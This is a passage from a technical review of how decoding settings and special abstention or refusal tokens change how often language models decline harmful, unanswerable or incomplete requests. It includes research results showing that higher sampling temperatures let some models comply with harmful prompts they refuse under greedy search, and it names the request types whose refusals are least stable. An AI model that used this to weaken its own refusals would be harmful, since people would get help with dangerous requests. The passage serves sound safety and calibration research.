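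These figures partly measure how well harmful prompts can be recognised, which is easier than predicting a refusal. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its last message came from a collection of harmful prompts, whatever the model replied. They also used the whole set of token probabilities, so the results don't show that the chosen token alone settles the reply. They left the reasoning empty for the study's two reasoning models, which removed the stage at which such a model might reconsider.

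Some of their ordinary requests lacked necessary information, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. In small models, many of these had first-token probabilities close to those for harmful requests. A model may therefore begin its response in a similar way whether it is unable or unwilling to help.

Howard and colleagues examined the model's internal state one step earlier, after it has processed the prompt but before it generates any text. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 prompts to predict from this state whether greedy search would produce a refusal. On 500 other prompts, its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, was between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven models. These figures may be slightly high because they also used those 500 prompts to help choose which layer's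 state to give the classifier.

Half of those prompts were harmful, so the classifier may mostly have been detecting harmful requests. Kazei's test controls for this better by comparing abstentions only with wrong answers, and by testing the classifier against others that used only the question's text or features. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC was 0.944, and accuracy was 7.4 percentage points above the best of the others. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. In two of the three models, the internal state contained information about the coming abstention that was not obvious from the question.

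Under greedy search the prompt fully determines the reply, so some information that predicts a refusal has to exist before the first token. The more informative finding is that a linear classifier can read it at that point. But a refusal can be predictable even if the model doesn't give it a high probability. If greedy search always refuses a prompt with an abstention mass of 0.55, a classifier can predict that refusal perfectly, although nearly half of pure samples would answer.

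Howard and colleagues describe the refusal as coming before its wording. They applied Qwen2.5's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which word each layer would predict if it were the last. In 17 refusals, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28. Their classifier for this model also read layer 22, but at the end of the prompt, several tokens before "sorry". So the refusal can be detected earlier in the text, though not clearly at an earlier layer. They caution that tracing words this way doesn't locate the point at which the model decides.

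### Whether the opening settles the reply

The three bird cases assumed that an opening leads only to answers or only to abstentions. Real openings are less binding. "The" can begin "The robin" or "The question doesn't say". Write $M(x,t)$ for the abstention mass once the reply to $x$ has started with token $t$. The abstention mass before the first token is then the average

$$M(x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, M(x,t).$$

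Greedy search replaces this average with the value for the most probable token. If $M(x,t)$ is similar for all the likely first tokens, the choice among them has little effect, and any bias has to arise later in decoding.

Kazei tested how strongly a reply's opening words commit Qwen3-1.7B to abstaining. The experiment used 30 questions about recent events that the model had answered wrongly, and shifted the model's internal state towards abstaining just before the first token. With a fairly strong shift, 97% of the replies opened with abstaining words, but only 30% were abstentions. Most of the others went on to answer, since an opening such as "As of" can introduce a fact as easily as an admission of ignorance. Supplying the opening words without changing the internal state had about the same effect, producing abstentions in roughly one reply in three.

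Gemma 2 2B declined in 30% to 40% of cases after moderate shifts and in 87% after a very large one. These rates are rough because the sample was only 30 questions, and the model would otherwise have answered those questions. An abstaining first word would probably lead the model to decline more often on questions where it already gives abstention a high total probability, split over several openings.

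Training can also strengthen the effect of a response's opening on what follows. According to *Refusal Tokens* (2024), a model trained to put a special token before every refusal becomes very likely to refuse once that token appears.

Once a model starts to answer, it is harder for it to decline, at least in the replies that Howard and colleagues examined. Of 8,512 refusals by seven models under greedy decoding, only 31 began by complying. In 29 of these, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, often straight after offering to help. These 31 replies were also few compared with the about 10,000 in which the models did not refuse. But most of those 10,000 were replies to harmless requests, which gave the models no reason to decline, and the study cut all replies off at 128 tokens.

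Early errors can lead to more errors because each token depends on the text before it. After "The robin", a sentence about the garden where the neighbour saw it follows more naturally than an admission that nobody could know. This dependence adds no decoder bias under pure sampling, because the model's probabilities for complete replies already include it. With greedy search, however, a narrow preference for one opening can lead to a full answer with a low total probability.

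Reasoning models have more opportunity to change course because they can write thousands of tokens before the final answer begins. A model could start solving a problem, notice that a number is missing, and decline to answer. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* showed that these models often notice such flaws and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that methods for improving reasoning made answers more accurate but abstention worse.

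The relation between accuracy and abstention also depended on the type of question. Greater accuracy was associated with better abstention on mathematics problems with missing information, but with worse abstention on questions about events after the model's training data ended. A missing number can become obvious during a calculation, whereas a model can recall an outdated fact without encountering a contradiction.

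*Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to abstain and then explain what was missing did improve its behaviour. The ability to reconsider is evidently not enough if training does little to encourage abstaining. None of this work isolates the effect of an early token. That would require starting the same reasoning with different openings and counting how often each leads to an abstention.

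### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a possible comparison because they fill in a reply over several steps, in any order, and so don't have to choose the first word first. Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAP* that this suits decisions about whether to answer, because the model can still revise an earlier choice when evidence appears late in the process. They gave such models an extra position outside the visible text, with four possible labels: answer, wait, ask for clarification, or refuse as unsafe. The model predicts the label again at every step from the prompt and the current draft.

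The label avoids the competition between wordings because it covers every way of phrasing a refusal. A left-to-right model could use such a label too. Filling in words in a different order would not add up the probabilities of the different wordings. If six abstaining words each have a probability of 0.1 at some position and an answer has 0.4, a rule that takes the most probable word still picks the answer, although abstaining has a total probability of 0.6.

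With the method, LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, refused all 144 harmful requests in one test and none of 500 borderline but harmless ones in another. Preeti and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data. When trained on only 456 unsafe prompts, the model recognized 20.5% of the unsafe requests in a third test. When trained on 2,851 prompts from a more varied collection, it recognized all of them. A version trained on only 500 prompts from the same collection did almost as well.

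Preeti and colleagues compared refusals by LLaDA and by a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, which writes from left to right. The two had different safety training, so the comparison does not show whether the order of writing affects refusal. The study also did not test whether the models decline questions for lack of knowledge. A fair test would train a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, leave out the special label, and measure how often each declines the same unanswerable questions.

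## What temperature and truncated sampling do to refusals

Temperature and truncated sampling can make a model more or less likely to decline, depending on whether declining or answering is already more likely and how many different ways each kind of reply can begin.

### How temperature changes the odds of declining

Temperature raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the first token decides between answering and abstaining, and that the model gives the abstaining token a probability of $a$ and a single answering token the rest. At temperature $T$, the chance of abstaining becomes

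$$a_T = \frac{a^{1/T}}{a^{1/T} + (1-a)^{1/T}}.$$

Lowering the temperature increases the probability of whichever is already more likely, answering or abstaining, while raising it moves both probabilities towards one half. An abstention with a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1 has odds of 2 to 3. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 4 to 9, so the probability falls to 0.31. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the original odds, so the probability rises to 0.45. Greedy search, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, never abstains in this case. An abstention that starts at 0.6 becomes more likely at low temperature and less likely at high temperature.

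The number of openings also matters when there are more than two. The table adds the three versions of the question about the neighbour's bird, in which the model splits its abstentions or its answers among several first tokens.

| Openings | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One abstention at 0.4, one answer | 0 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| One abstention at 0.6, one answer | 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
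| Six ways to decline, one answer | 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One way to decline, ten one-word answers | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| One way to decline, ten answers starting with "The" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

As the temperature rises, every opening approaches the same probability, which favors whichever of declining or answering has more possible openings. The chance of declining approaches 6/7 with six ways to decline and one answer, and 1/11 with one way to decline and ten answers. In a real vocabulary, most tokens cannot start a sensible reply, so a very high temperature mainly produces nonsense.

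Temperature also affects every later token. Suppose a stock refusal has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 against a single alternative. The model completes the phrase in 77% of samples at a temperature of 1 but only 36% at a temperature of 2. The other samples may still decline in different words, such as "I can't" instead of "I cannot".

### What truncation removes

Truncation reduces some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which temperature never does. Suppose the four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.75, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, and only the one at 0.06 begins an abstention. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, which together have a probability of 0.91, and removes the abstention. Min-p sampling keeps tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.075, so min-p also removes the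 abstention.

If the abstention token has probability 0.75 instead, the same rules make abstaining more likely. The table shows the chance of abstaining in each case.

| Setting | Abstention has 0.06 | Abstention has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

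The last two rows apply temperature before truncation, which Aboulalaâ describes as the conventional order. DeepSeek's reported settings, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, remove an abstention that top-p 0.95 alone would keep, because the lower temperature first reduces its probability to about 0.014. A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities so much that top-p 0.9 keeps all four tokens.

Top-p sampling removes at most $1-p$ of the probability at each step, so with p = 0.9 and temperature 1, it changes the chance of an abstaining first token by at most 10 percentage points. Min-p has no such limit. If "Robin" has a probability of 0.4 and thirty abstaining openings have 0.02 each, min-p 0.1 deletes all thirty and the model always names the robin, a decoder bias of −0.6. Top-p 0.9 would keep 25 of the thirty, and the model would still decline in 56% of samples.

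### Refusals of harmful requests up to a temperature of 1

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial compliance or compliance. A model's 20 replies to the same request received more than one label for 18.4% of requests with Gemma, the most stable model, and for 27.7% with Qwen3, the least stable.

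Such changes became more common as the temperature rose. On average, the five runs disagreed on 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. Some of the disagreement had causes other than sampling. Even at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware, and the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. Many changes were also small. Counting partial compliance as refusal cuts the average share of requests with any change from 24.9% to 11.4%.

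Changing labels are a sign of variability rather than bias. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.9, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five pure samples won't be a refusal, even though the decoder bias is zero. Detecting bias requires comparing overall refusal rates.

The overall rates in this study don't show that sampling weakens refusals. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, and the study's other counts imply an average of about 6% across all temperatures. Larsen switched off top-k and top-p, so the runs at 1.0 sampled directly from the models' own probabilities. At face value, the lower temperatures made these models comply more often than those probabilities imply.

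Larsen offers another explanation, that text sampled at temperature 1.0 may be too incoherent to count as compliance. An example from Aboulalaâ makes this plausible: if implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step, a pure sample of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain one. The judge had no label for incoherent replies. The study also doesn't give refusal rates for each temperature, so some of the lost compliance may have become partial compliance rather than refusals.

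Sampling can change the outcome only when the model gives both refusing and complying a substantial probability, and such requests clustered in a few subjects. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama 3.1, under a different judge, 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

### Greedy refusals at a temperature of 2

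Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven open-weight models, using 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy search, then drew ten samples per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote. At 2.0, the models still refused 84.0% to 97.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy search, depending on the model and dataset. At 1.0, the range was 94.0% to 99.7%.

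Some of these losses would occur even without a bias against refusing, because the prompts were chosen from those that greedy search refused. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 prompts with probability 0.6 and each of another 1,000 with probability 0.4. Greedy search refuses all of the first thousand and none of the second. Pure sampling refuses about 600 of the first and 400 of the second, so the total is still about 1,000. But counting only the first thousand would show that about 40% of the refusals had disappeared. A group that consists entirely of refusals can only lose them, so a fair count must include the prompts that greedy search answered and sampling refused.

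The study's appendices contain enough figures for an approximate count. The seven models refused 83.2% of the harmful prompts under greedy search and 79.7% when sampling at temperature 2.0, a net fall of 3.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy search. In an average run at temperature 2.0, it no longer refused about 76 of those prompts, 12 of them because it produced incoherent text, but it refused about 41 others that it had not refused under greedy search. These new refusals offset more than half of the loss.

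With harmless prompts included, an average run over all seven models lost about 770 of the 8,512 refusals from greedy decoding and gained at most 530 new ones. The gain is an upper limit because the figures for harmless prompts don't separate refusals from incoherent replies. The total number of refusals therefore fell by at least 240, or about 3%. High temperature reduced refusals overall, but if the gain was near its upper limit, the reduction was much smaller than the retention rates suggest.

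Qwen3.8-27B, which had the lowest retention rate, moved towards 50% on both harmful and harmless prompts, as the two-option calculation predicts. Its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 88.6% to 80.0%, and its answers to harmless ones fell from 90.9% to 83.2%. On one of the three datasets, its answers to harmless prompts fell by 11.6 points. Incoherent text can't explain that whole drop, because it made up at most 7.2% of the model's replies on any dataset at temperature 2.0. The model must also have refused some harmless prompts that it had answered under greedy search.

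None of these figures measures decoder bias in the strict sense, because neither greedy search nor a temperature of 2.0 gives the model's own abstention rate. Truncation was also on throughout, and it may have protected many refusals. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ran with a top-p of 0.8. If a refusing first token has a probability of 0.95 against one alternative, a temperature of 2.0 lowers it to 0.81. That is still above the 0.8 cutoff, so top-p removes the alternative and the model always starts to refuse. With weaker truncation, the text can break down. At a temperature of 2.0 and its default top-p of 0.9, 99.97% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were incoherent, and the researchers had to give it a different truncation rule.

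Higher temperatures changed the wording of refusals much more than their number. On the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy search, the share of samples that opened with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1.0 to 47.3% at 2.0. The share that refused in any wording fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. Counting only the refusals that opened with a known phrase would have greatly overstated the effect of temperature.

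Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which deliberately biases decoding toward refusal. It returns the greedy reply if that reply opens as a refusal, and otherwise samples at high temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, this raised the average share of greedy refusals that were preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The method does not prevent sampling from adding more refusals. Across all seven models, it answered 87.7% of the harmless prompts, compared with 90.0% for greedy search and 89.3% for ordinary sampling.

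### "I don't know" at different temperatures

Temperature may affect a model's refusals to answer differently when it lacks knowledge than when a request seems harmful, but there is very little evidence on this. There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that measures, at several temperatures, how often a model responds to factual questions by saying in its own words that it doesn't know.

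The closest measurement comes from Ling and colleagues, who varied the temperature on true-or-false questions with an "Unknown" option. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Olmo 3 7B on two sets of questions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made "Unknown" clearly more common in two of the four combinations of model and question set, by 5.2 points for Gemini on one set and 7.4 points for Olmo on the other. Every question had a definite answer, so the extra abstentions were mistakes.

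Flattening the probabilities of three options would pull each towards one third. That cannot explain why Gemini chose "Unknown" more often at the higher temperature, because it already chose it for 38.6% of the questions in that set at temperature 0. The models reasoned in writing before they chose, and perhaps the higher temperature left more of that reasoning without a clear conclusion.

Repeated runs suggest why the effect was small. Ling and colleagues took questions on which three models had chosen "Unknown" and asked each question three more times. The models chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of these questions. If abstention had been equally likely on every question, the figure would have been about 8.2%. Abstentions were therefore concentrated on particular questions, where the probability of "Unknown" was high enough for the models to choose it repeatedly.

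*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models that direct robots decline unsuitable instructions, found a similar pattern for GPT 5.4 Mini. The model's abstention rate stayed roughly stable as the temperature rose from 0, then increased modestly at 2.

Studies of factual questions have measured recall and hallucination rather than abstention. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. A model could keep the same recall while replacing wrong answers with "I don't know", so this result doesn't show how often the models abstained. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) notes that higher temperatures typically produce more hallucinated answers, but these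 could replace either correct answers or abstentions.

Differences between models are far larger than any of these temperature effects. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models took a multiple-choice test on Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63.0%. That range is more than eight times the largest temperature effect Ling and colleagues found, although the test is not directly comparable with the others.

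Tests with fixed options also leave out the case in which temperature should matter most. When a model is unsure of a fact, its probability may be split between one stock "I don't know" and many different guesses, as in the example with ten one-word answers. In that example, a temperature of 2 would cut the chance of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.17, whereas the tests with an "Unknown" option and with robots showed small increases.

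## Giving abstention its own token or answer option

Ordinary abstentions are hard to compare with answers because their wording and length vary. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models hallucinate instead of abstaining, lists 17 tokens that can begin an abstention, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". Broader versions of the list, with 24 and 36 tokens, add ambiguous openings such as "The" and further apologies. Developers can avoid this variety by giving the model one special token, or one numbered answer option, that means "no answer".

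### What a single token makes measurable

Suppose a model can decline only by starting its reply with one special token, and that this token always leads to an abstention. The token's probability at the first step, $a$, is then the model's total probability of abstaining. A developer can get $a$ from one calculation, without sampling, and it doesn't depend on the length or wording of the abstention. The developer can also set a threshold $T$ so that the model declines whenever $a > T$.

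Greedy search chooses the abstention token when its probability exceeds a threshold that depends on how the answers begin. The threshold is 0.5 when the only alternative is a single token that means "answer", but about 0.09 when the alternatives are the ten one-word bird names. A special token gives every abstention the same wording, but the probability of answering is still split among the different answers.

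An explicit threshold can also cancel decoder bias. Suppose $a$ varies evenly between 0 and 0.4 over a hundred questions. Pure sampling declines about 20. Greedy search with a single alternative declines none, so its average bias is −0.20. Declining whenever $a$ is above 0.32 rejects the 20 questions with the highest $a$, so the average bias is zero. Finding that threshold requires knowing the average of $a$.

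### A token trained on the model's mistakes

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an IDK token to existing models and trained them further on ordinary text. The training needs no labels for what a model knows, because the text shows whether each next-token prediction was right. When the model's most probable token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to IDK. That part is

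$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the correct token, $p_{\text{top}}$ is the highest probability of any token, and $\Pi$ is an upper limit, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.5.

For example, suppose a model reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the training target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for IDK. If "France" had been the most probable token, $\lambda$ would be zero, and an extra penalty would lower the probability of IDK. Without these safeguards, the models learned to put most of their probability on IDK regardless of the text.

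With the limit at 0.5, the target probability for IDK is never higher than that for the correct token in any one example. IDK can still become the most probable token, because it is the same token in every example while the correct token changes. Suppose ten different words are correct equally often after similar text, and $\lambda$ averages 0.3. The average target is then 0.07 for each word and 0.3 for IDK. Greedy search would choose IDK every time, as it chose "I don't know" over ten one-word birds, although the ten words together have 70% of the probability.

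Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. They also trained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested the models mainly on completing factual sentences. Three sets of sentences came from a collection called LAMA, and the others were questions from TriviaQA and PopQA that GPT-4 had rewritten as incomplete sentences.

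The table gives the results for Mistral. Precision is the share of completed sentences that the model got right, and recall is the share of all sentences that it got right. Dividing recall by precision gives the share of sentences it completed, and it abstained on the rest.

| Test | Accuracy before | Precision after | Recall after | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 43% |
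| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 26% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 38% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 28% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 74% |

On TriviaQA, wrong completions fell from 48% of all sentences to about 20%, with no loss of correct ones. On PopQA, they fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but the model also lost more than two-fifths of its correct completions. On the SQuAD sentences, BERT's precision rose from 9.5% to 80.2%, but it abstained on about 92% of them.

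Training on the same text without the IDK token changed Mistral's accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so the gains didn't come from new facts in the text. However, two methods that didn't change Mistral's weights had much of the same effect. One abstained whenever the first token's probability fell below a threshold tuned on separate data. On PopQA, it abstained on 68% of sentences, with 64.6% precision and 20.6% recall. The other sampled several completions and abstained unless more than half had similar meanings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within two points of the IDK model's on all five tests.

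The two methods that require no training show that a selection rule can greatly increase abstention without changing the model's weights. Neither they nor replacing the top beam answer with an abstention shows that ordinary decoding suppresses abstentions, because all three ignore the probability the model gives to declining. The IDK model can't show this either, because training changed its weights and Cohen and colleagues did not compare decoding rules on the factual tests.

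The special token also had side effects. In the two smallest Pythia models, the initial probability of IDK was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, and training became unstable. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right. In summarization tests, Cohen and colleagues excluded the IDK token from greedy search because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text. With IDK excluded, Mistral's summaries scored at most 0.3 points lower than before training.

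*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model choose an abstention token at any step of its reasoning. Choosing the token ends the reply at once and triggers a fallback. A fixed reward for choosing it controls how often the model abstains.

The IDK token also did not capture every abstention. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of Mistral's outputs that did not contain the right answer, and in 16% of them the model had abstained in words such as "unknown" or "mystery".

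### A movable threshold for declining

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that each began with one of two special tokens, "refuse" or "respond". The refuse token marked all kinds of abstention, including in response to unsafe requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person with opinions. After training, the model normally generates one of the two tokens and then a matching reply. A developer can instead force the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold $T$.

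If nearly all the probability is on these two tokens, a threshold of $T$ has the same effect as adding

$$b = \log\frac{1-T}{T}$$

to the refuse token's score and then using greedy search. A threshold of 0.5 adds nothing, and a threshold of 0.1 adds about 2.2. Moving the threshold is therefore a way of adding a known bias for or against declining.

The main training data included about 10,000 requests that the model should decline and 1,000 similar "contrast" requests that it should answer. The test set had 1,000 requests to decline and 379 contrast requests. The table compares ordinary sampling with a threshold of 0.1 for the model with a single refuse token.

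| Request | Declined, ordinary sampling | Declined, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Incomplete | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| No determinate answer | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Unsafe | 99.5% | 100% |
| Unsupported | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Contrast (should be answered) | 13.3% | 22.8% |

The lower threshold produced more correct abstentions and more incorrect ones, and the F1 score for abstaining barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.938. So the threshold controlled how often the model declined, but by this measure ordinary sampling had not been making it decline too rarely.

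Separate tokens for the five types of request allow finer control. With a threshold of 0.1 for two of these tokens, the model's abstention rate rose from 85.2% to 90.1% on requests that treated it as a person, and from 85.6% to 93.6% on requests with no determinate answer. False abstentions on contrast requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%, and F1 improved from 0.935 to 0.946. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same requests they used for testing.

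Using several refuse tokens splits the probability of declining again, since greedy search compares each token with "respond" separately. Jain and colleagues also tried adding up the five tokens' probabilities and comparing the sum with a threshold. This worked best at a threshold of 0.6, where F1 was 0.946, compared with 0.938 for ordinary sampling. In a separate experiment with questions about recent events and a single refuse token, the best threshold was 0.1. Since the best thresholds lay on both sides of 0.5, they don't suggest that default decoding generally needs a correction towards declining.

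The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how accurate the model's probabilities are after training. If the model assigns too little probability to declining, a threshold of 0.1 can improve the results even when the decoding rule follows the model's probabilities exactly. Jain and colleagues report an average gap of 0.12 between the refuse token's predicted probability and how often it occurred, but this figure ignores whether each prediction was too high or too low, so it can't show decoder bias.

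The refuse token's probability also only approximates the abstention mass. In one run over the test set, the model answered after 29 of 1,048 refuse tokens and declined after 46 of 323 respond tokens. On XSTest, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, a model trained with the token refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts. When Jain and colleagues blocked the refuse token, the model still refused 63.5% of them, so most of its refusals didn't depend on generating the token.

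Training with the abstention token changed the model's behaviour even without a threshold. Under ordinary sampling, adding the token to the same training data raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 and reduced false abstentions from 18.2% to 13.3%. The model also chose more consistently between answering and declining, making the same choice across five runs on 87% of requests with the token and 81% without it. But for a Mistral model, F1 rose only from 0.936 to 0.939 and false abstentions increased. Because training with the token can change behaviour by itself, comparing a model that has the token with an ordinary model mixes the effects of training and decoding.

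### Decoding with a second prompt that allows abstention

*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces contrastive decoding with abstention, which changes the decoder without training the model. The method runs the same model on three prompts at every step. The first contains only the question, so the model has to rely on its memory. The second adds a passage that may contain the answer. The third also includes the passage and tells the model to abstain if it lacks the information.

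The method then takes a weighted average of the next-token scores from the three prompts:

$$d = w_p d_p + w_c d_c + (1 - w_p - w_c)\, d_a.$$

Here $d_p$, $d_c$ and $d_a$ are the scores from memory, from the passage and from the abstention prompt. The abstention prompt gets the weight left over from the other two.

The weights depend on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Kim and colleagues also measure the entropy $\bar{H}$ for a blank version of each prompt, with placeholders instead of the question and passage. A source earns weight if the real prompt lowers the entropy:

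$$r = \max\left(\frac{\bar{H} - H}{\bar{H}},\, 0\right), \qquad w_p = \frac{r_p^2}{r_p + r_c}, \qquad w_c = \frac{r_c^2}{r_p + r_c}.$$

The paper prints the subtraction in $r$ in the reverse order, but that would reward uncertainty, which contradicts the paper's explanation. If the question lowers the entropy by 80% and the passage by 10%, memory gets a weight of 0.71, the passage 0.01 and the abstention prompt 0.28. If each lowers it by only 10%, the abstention prompt gets 0.90.

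To test the method, Kim and colleagues asked each model every question ten times at a temperature of 1. They treated a fact as known if at least eight answers were right and as unknown if none were. They paired each question with a relevant and an irrelevant passage. The model should abstain only when it doesn't know the fact and the passage is irrelevant, which was a quarter of cases. They tested four chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families using greedy search, with questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

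The next table shows how often Llama 3 8B declined unanswerable and answerable questions. These rates follow from the published accuracy, coverage and F1 scores, if coverage means the share of all cases handled correctly. The paper's formula for coverage also counts wrong abstentions, but that definition doesn't fit the other scores.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
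| Passage prompt | 1% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| Abstention prompt | 76% / 38% | 73% / 29% | 76% / 30% |
| Choice of prompt at the first token | 64% / 23% | 62% / 17% | 62% / 15% |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 61% / 20% | 65% / 14% | 67% / 12% |

*Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions declined, then the share of answerable questions declined.*

The models abstained almost entirely because of the abstention prompt. Without it, contrastive decoders had an abstention F1 of at most 3.1 out of 100, so reweighting memory and passage did not recover abstentions that greedy search had suppressed. The full method declined less often than the abstention prompt alone. It avoided many needless abstentions, which raised the share of answerable Natural Questions items answered correctly from 51% to 70%.

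The third row gives results for a simpler rule, which picks the prompt with the lowest entropy at the first token and uses it for the rest of the reply. This rule performed almost as well as recalculating the weights at every token, so most of the effect came from the first token. The correction using blank prompts mattered more than the recalculation. Without that correction, the full method performed almost exactly like the abstention prompt alone.

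Contrastive decoding with abstention needs five calculations per token, including two for the blank prompts. Kim and colleagues estimated that the method would roughly double the computation, since most of it comes from reading the passage twice. Llama 3 8B actually took 2.4 to 2.6 times as long as with the passage prompt alone, and up to 2.75 times as long with a variant that smooths the weights from one token to the next.

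### Abstention as a numbered answer

In a multiple-choice test, declining can be one of the listed options, so that every possible reply is a single digit. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. One of the first four options was always correct, but the researchers told the models in the prompt that this might not be so for some questions and that it was better to be "safe than sorry".

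Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the analysis, three of which appear below.

| Model | Correct without option 5 | Correct with it | Wrong with it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% |

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analyses because it abstained only 4% of the time. The published range therefore understates how much models differ, and the conclusions apply to models that readily used the option.

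All runs used greedy search except those with DeepSeek, which used sampling at a temperature of 0.7 because greedy search through its API did not return the probabilities. DeepSeek also had the highest abstention rate, but both the model and the decoding rule differed from the other runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain for each 0.1 rise in the probability of its chosen answer, measured without option 5 and corrected for overconfidence. But its abstentions were not very selective. Correct answers fell by 33.7 points when option 5 became available, close to the 36-point drop that abstaining at random would have caused.

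Even with numbered options, greedy search may not compare abstaining and answering fairly, because abstention has one digit while the probability of answering is split across four. As with the one-word bird names, the format favours abstaining when the model's probability is spread over several answers, and answering when it is concentrated on one.

The digits' probabilities would show which of these cases was more common, but Kumaran and colleagues mainly report them after a calibration step. For Gemma, this step was equivalent to a temperature of 5.1, and afterwards the best answer's probability averaged 0.37 and abstention's averaged 0.25. On a question with these values, the original odds would have been about 7 to 1 in favour of the answer, so greedy search and pure sampling would make the same choice about seven times in eight. The averages can't show how common such questions were.

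Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's internal state to test whether confidence affects abstention. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred one of the answers over option 5 and 25 on which it only slightly preferred one. They used the difference between the two groups' average internal states as a direction to add or subtract while the model processed other questions. Without this steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

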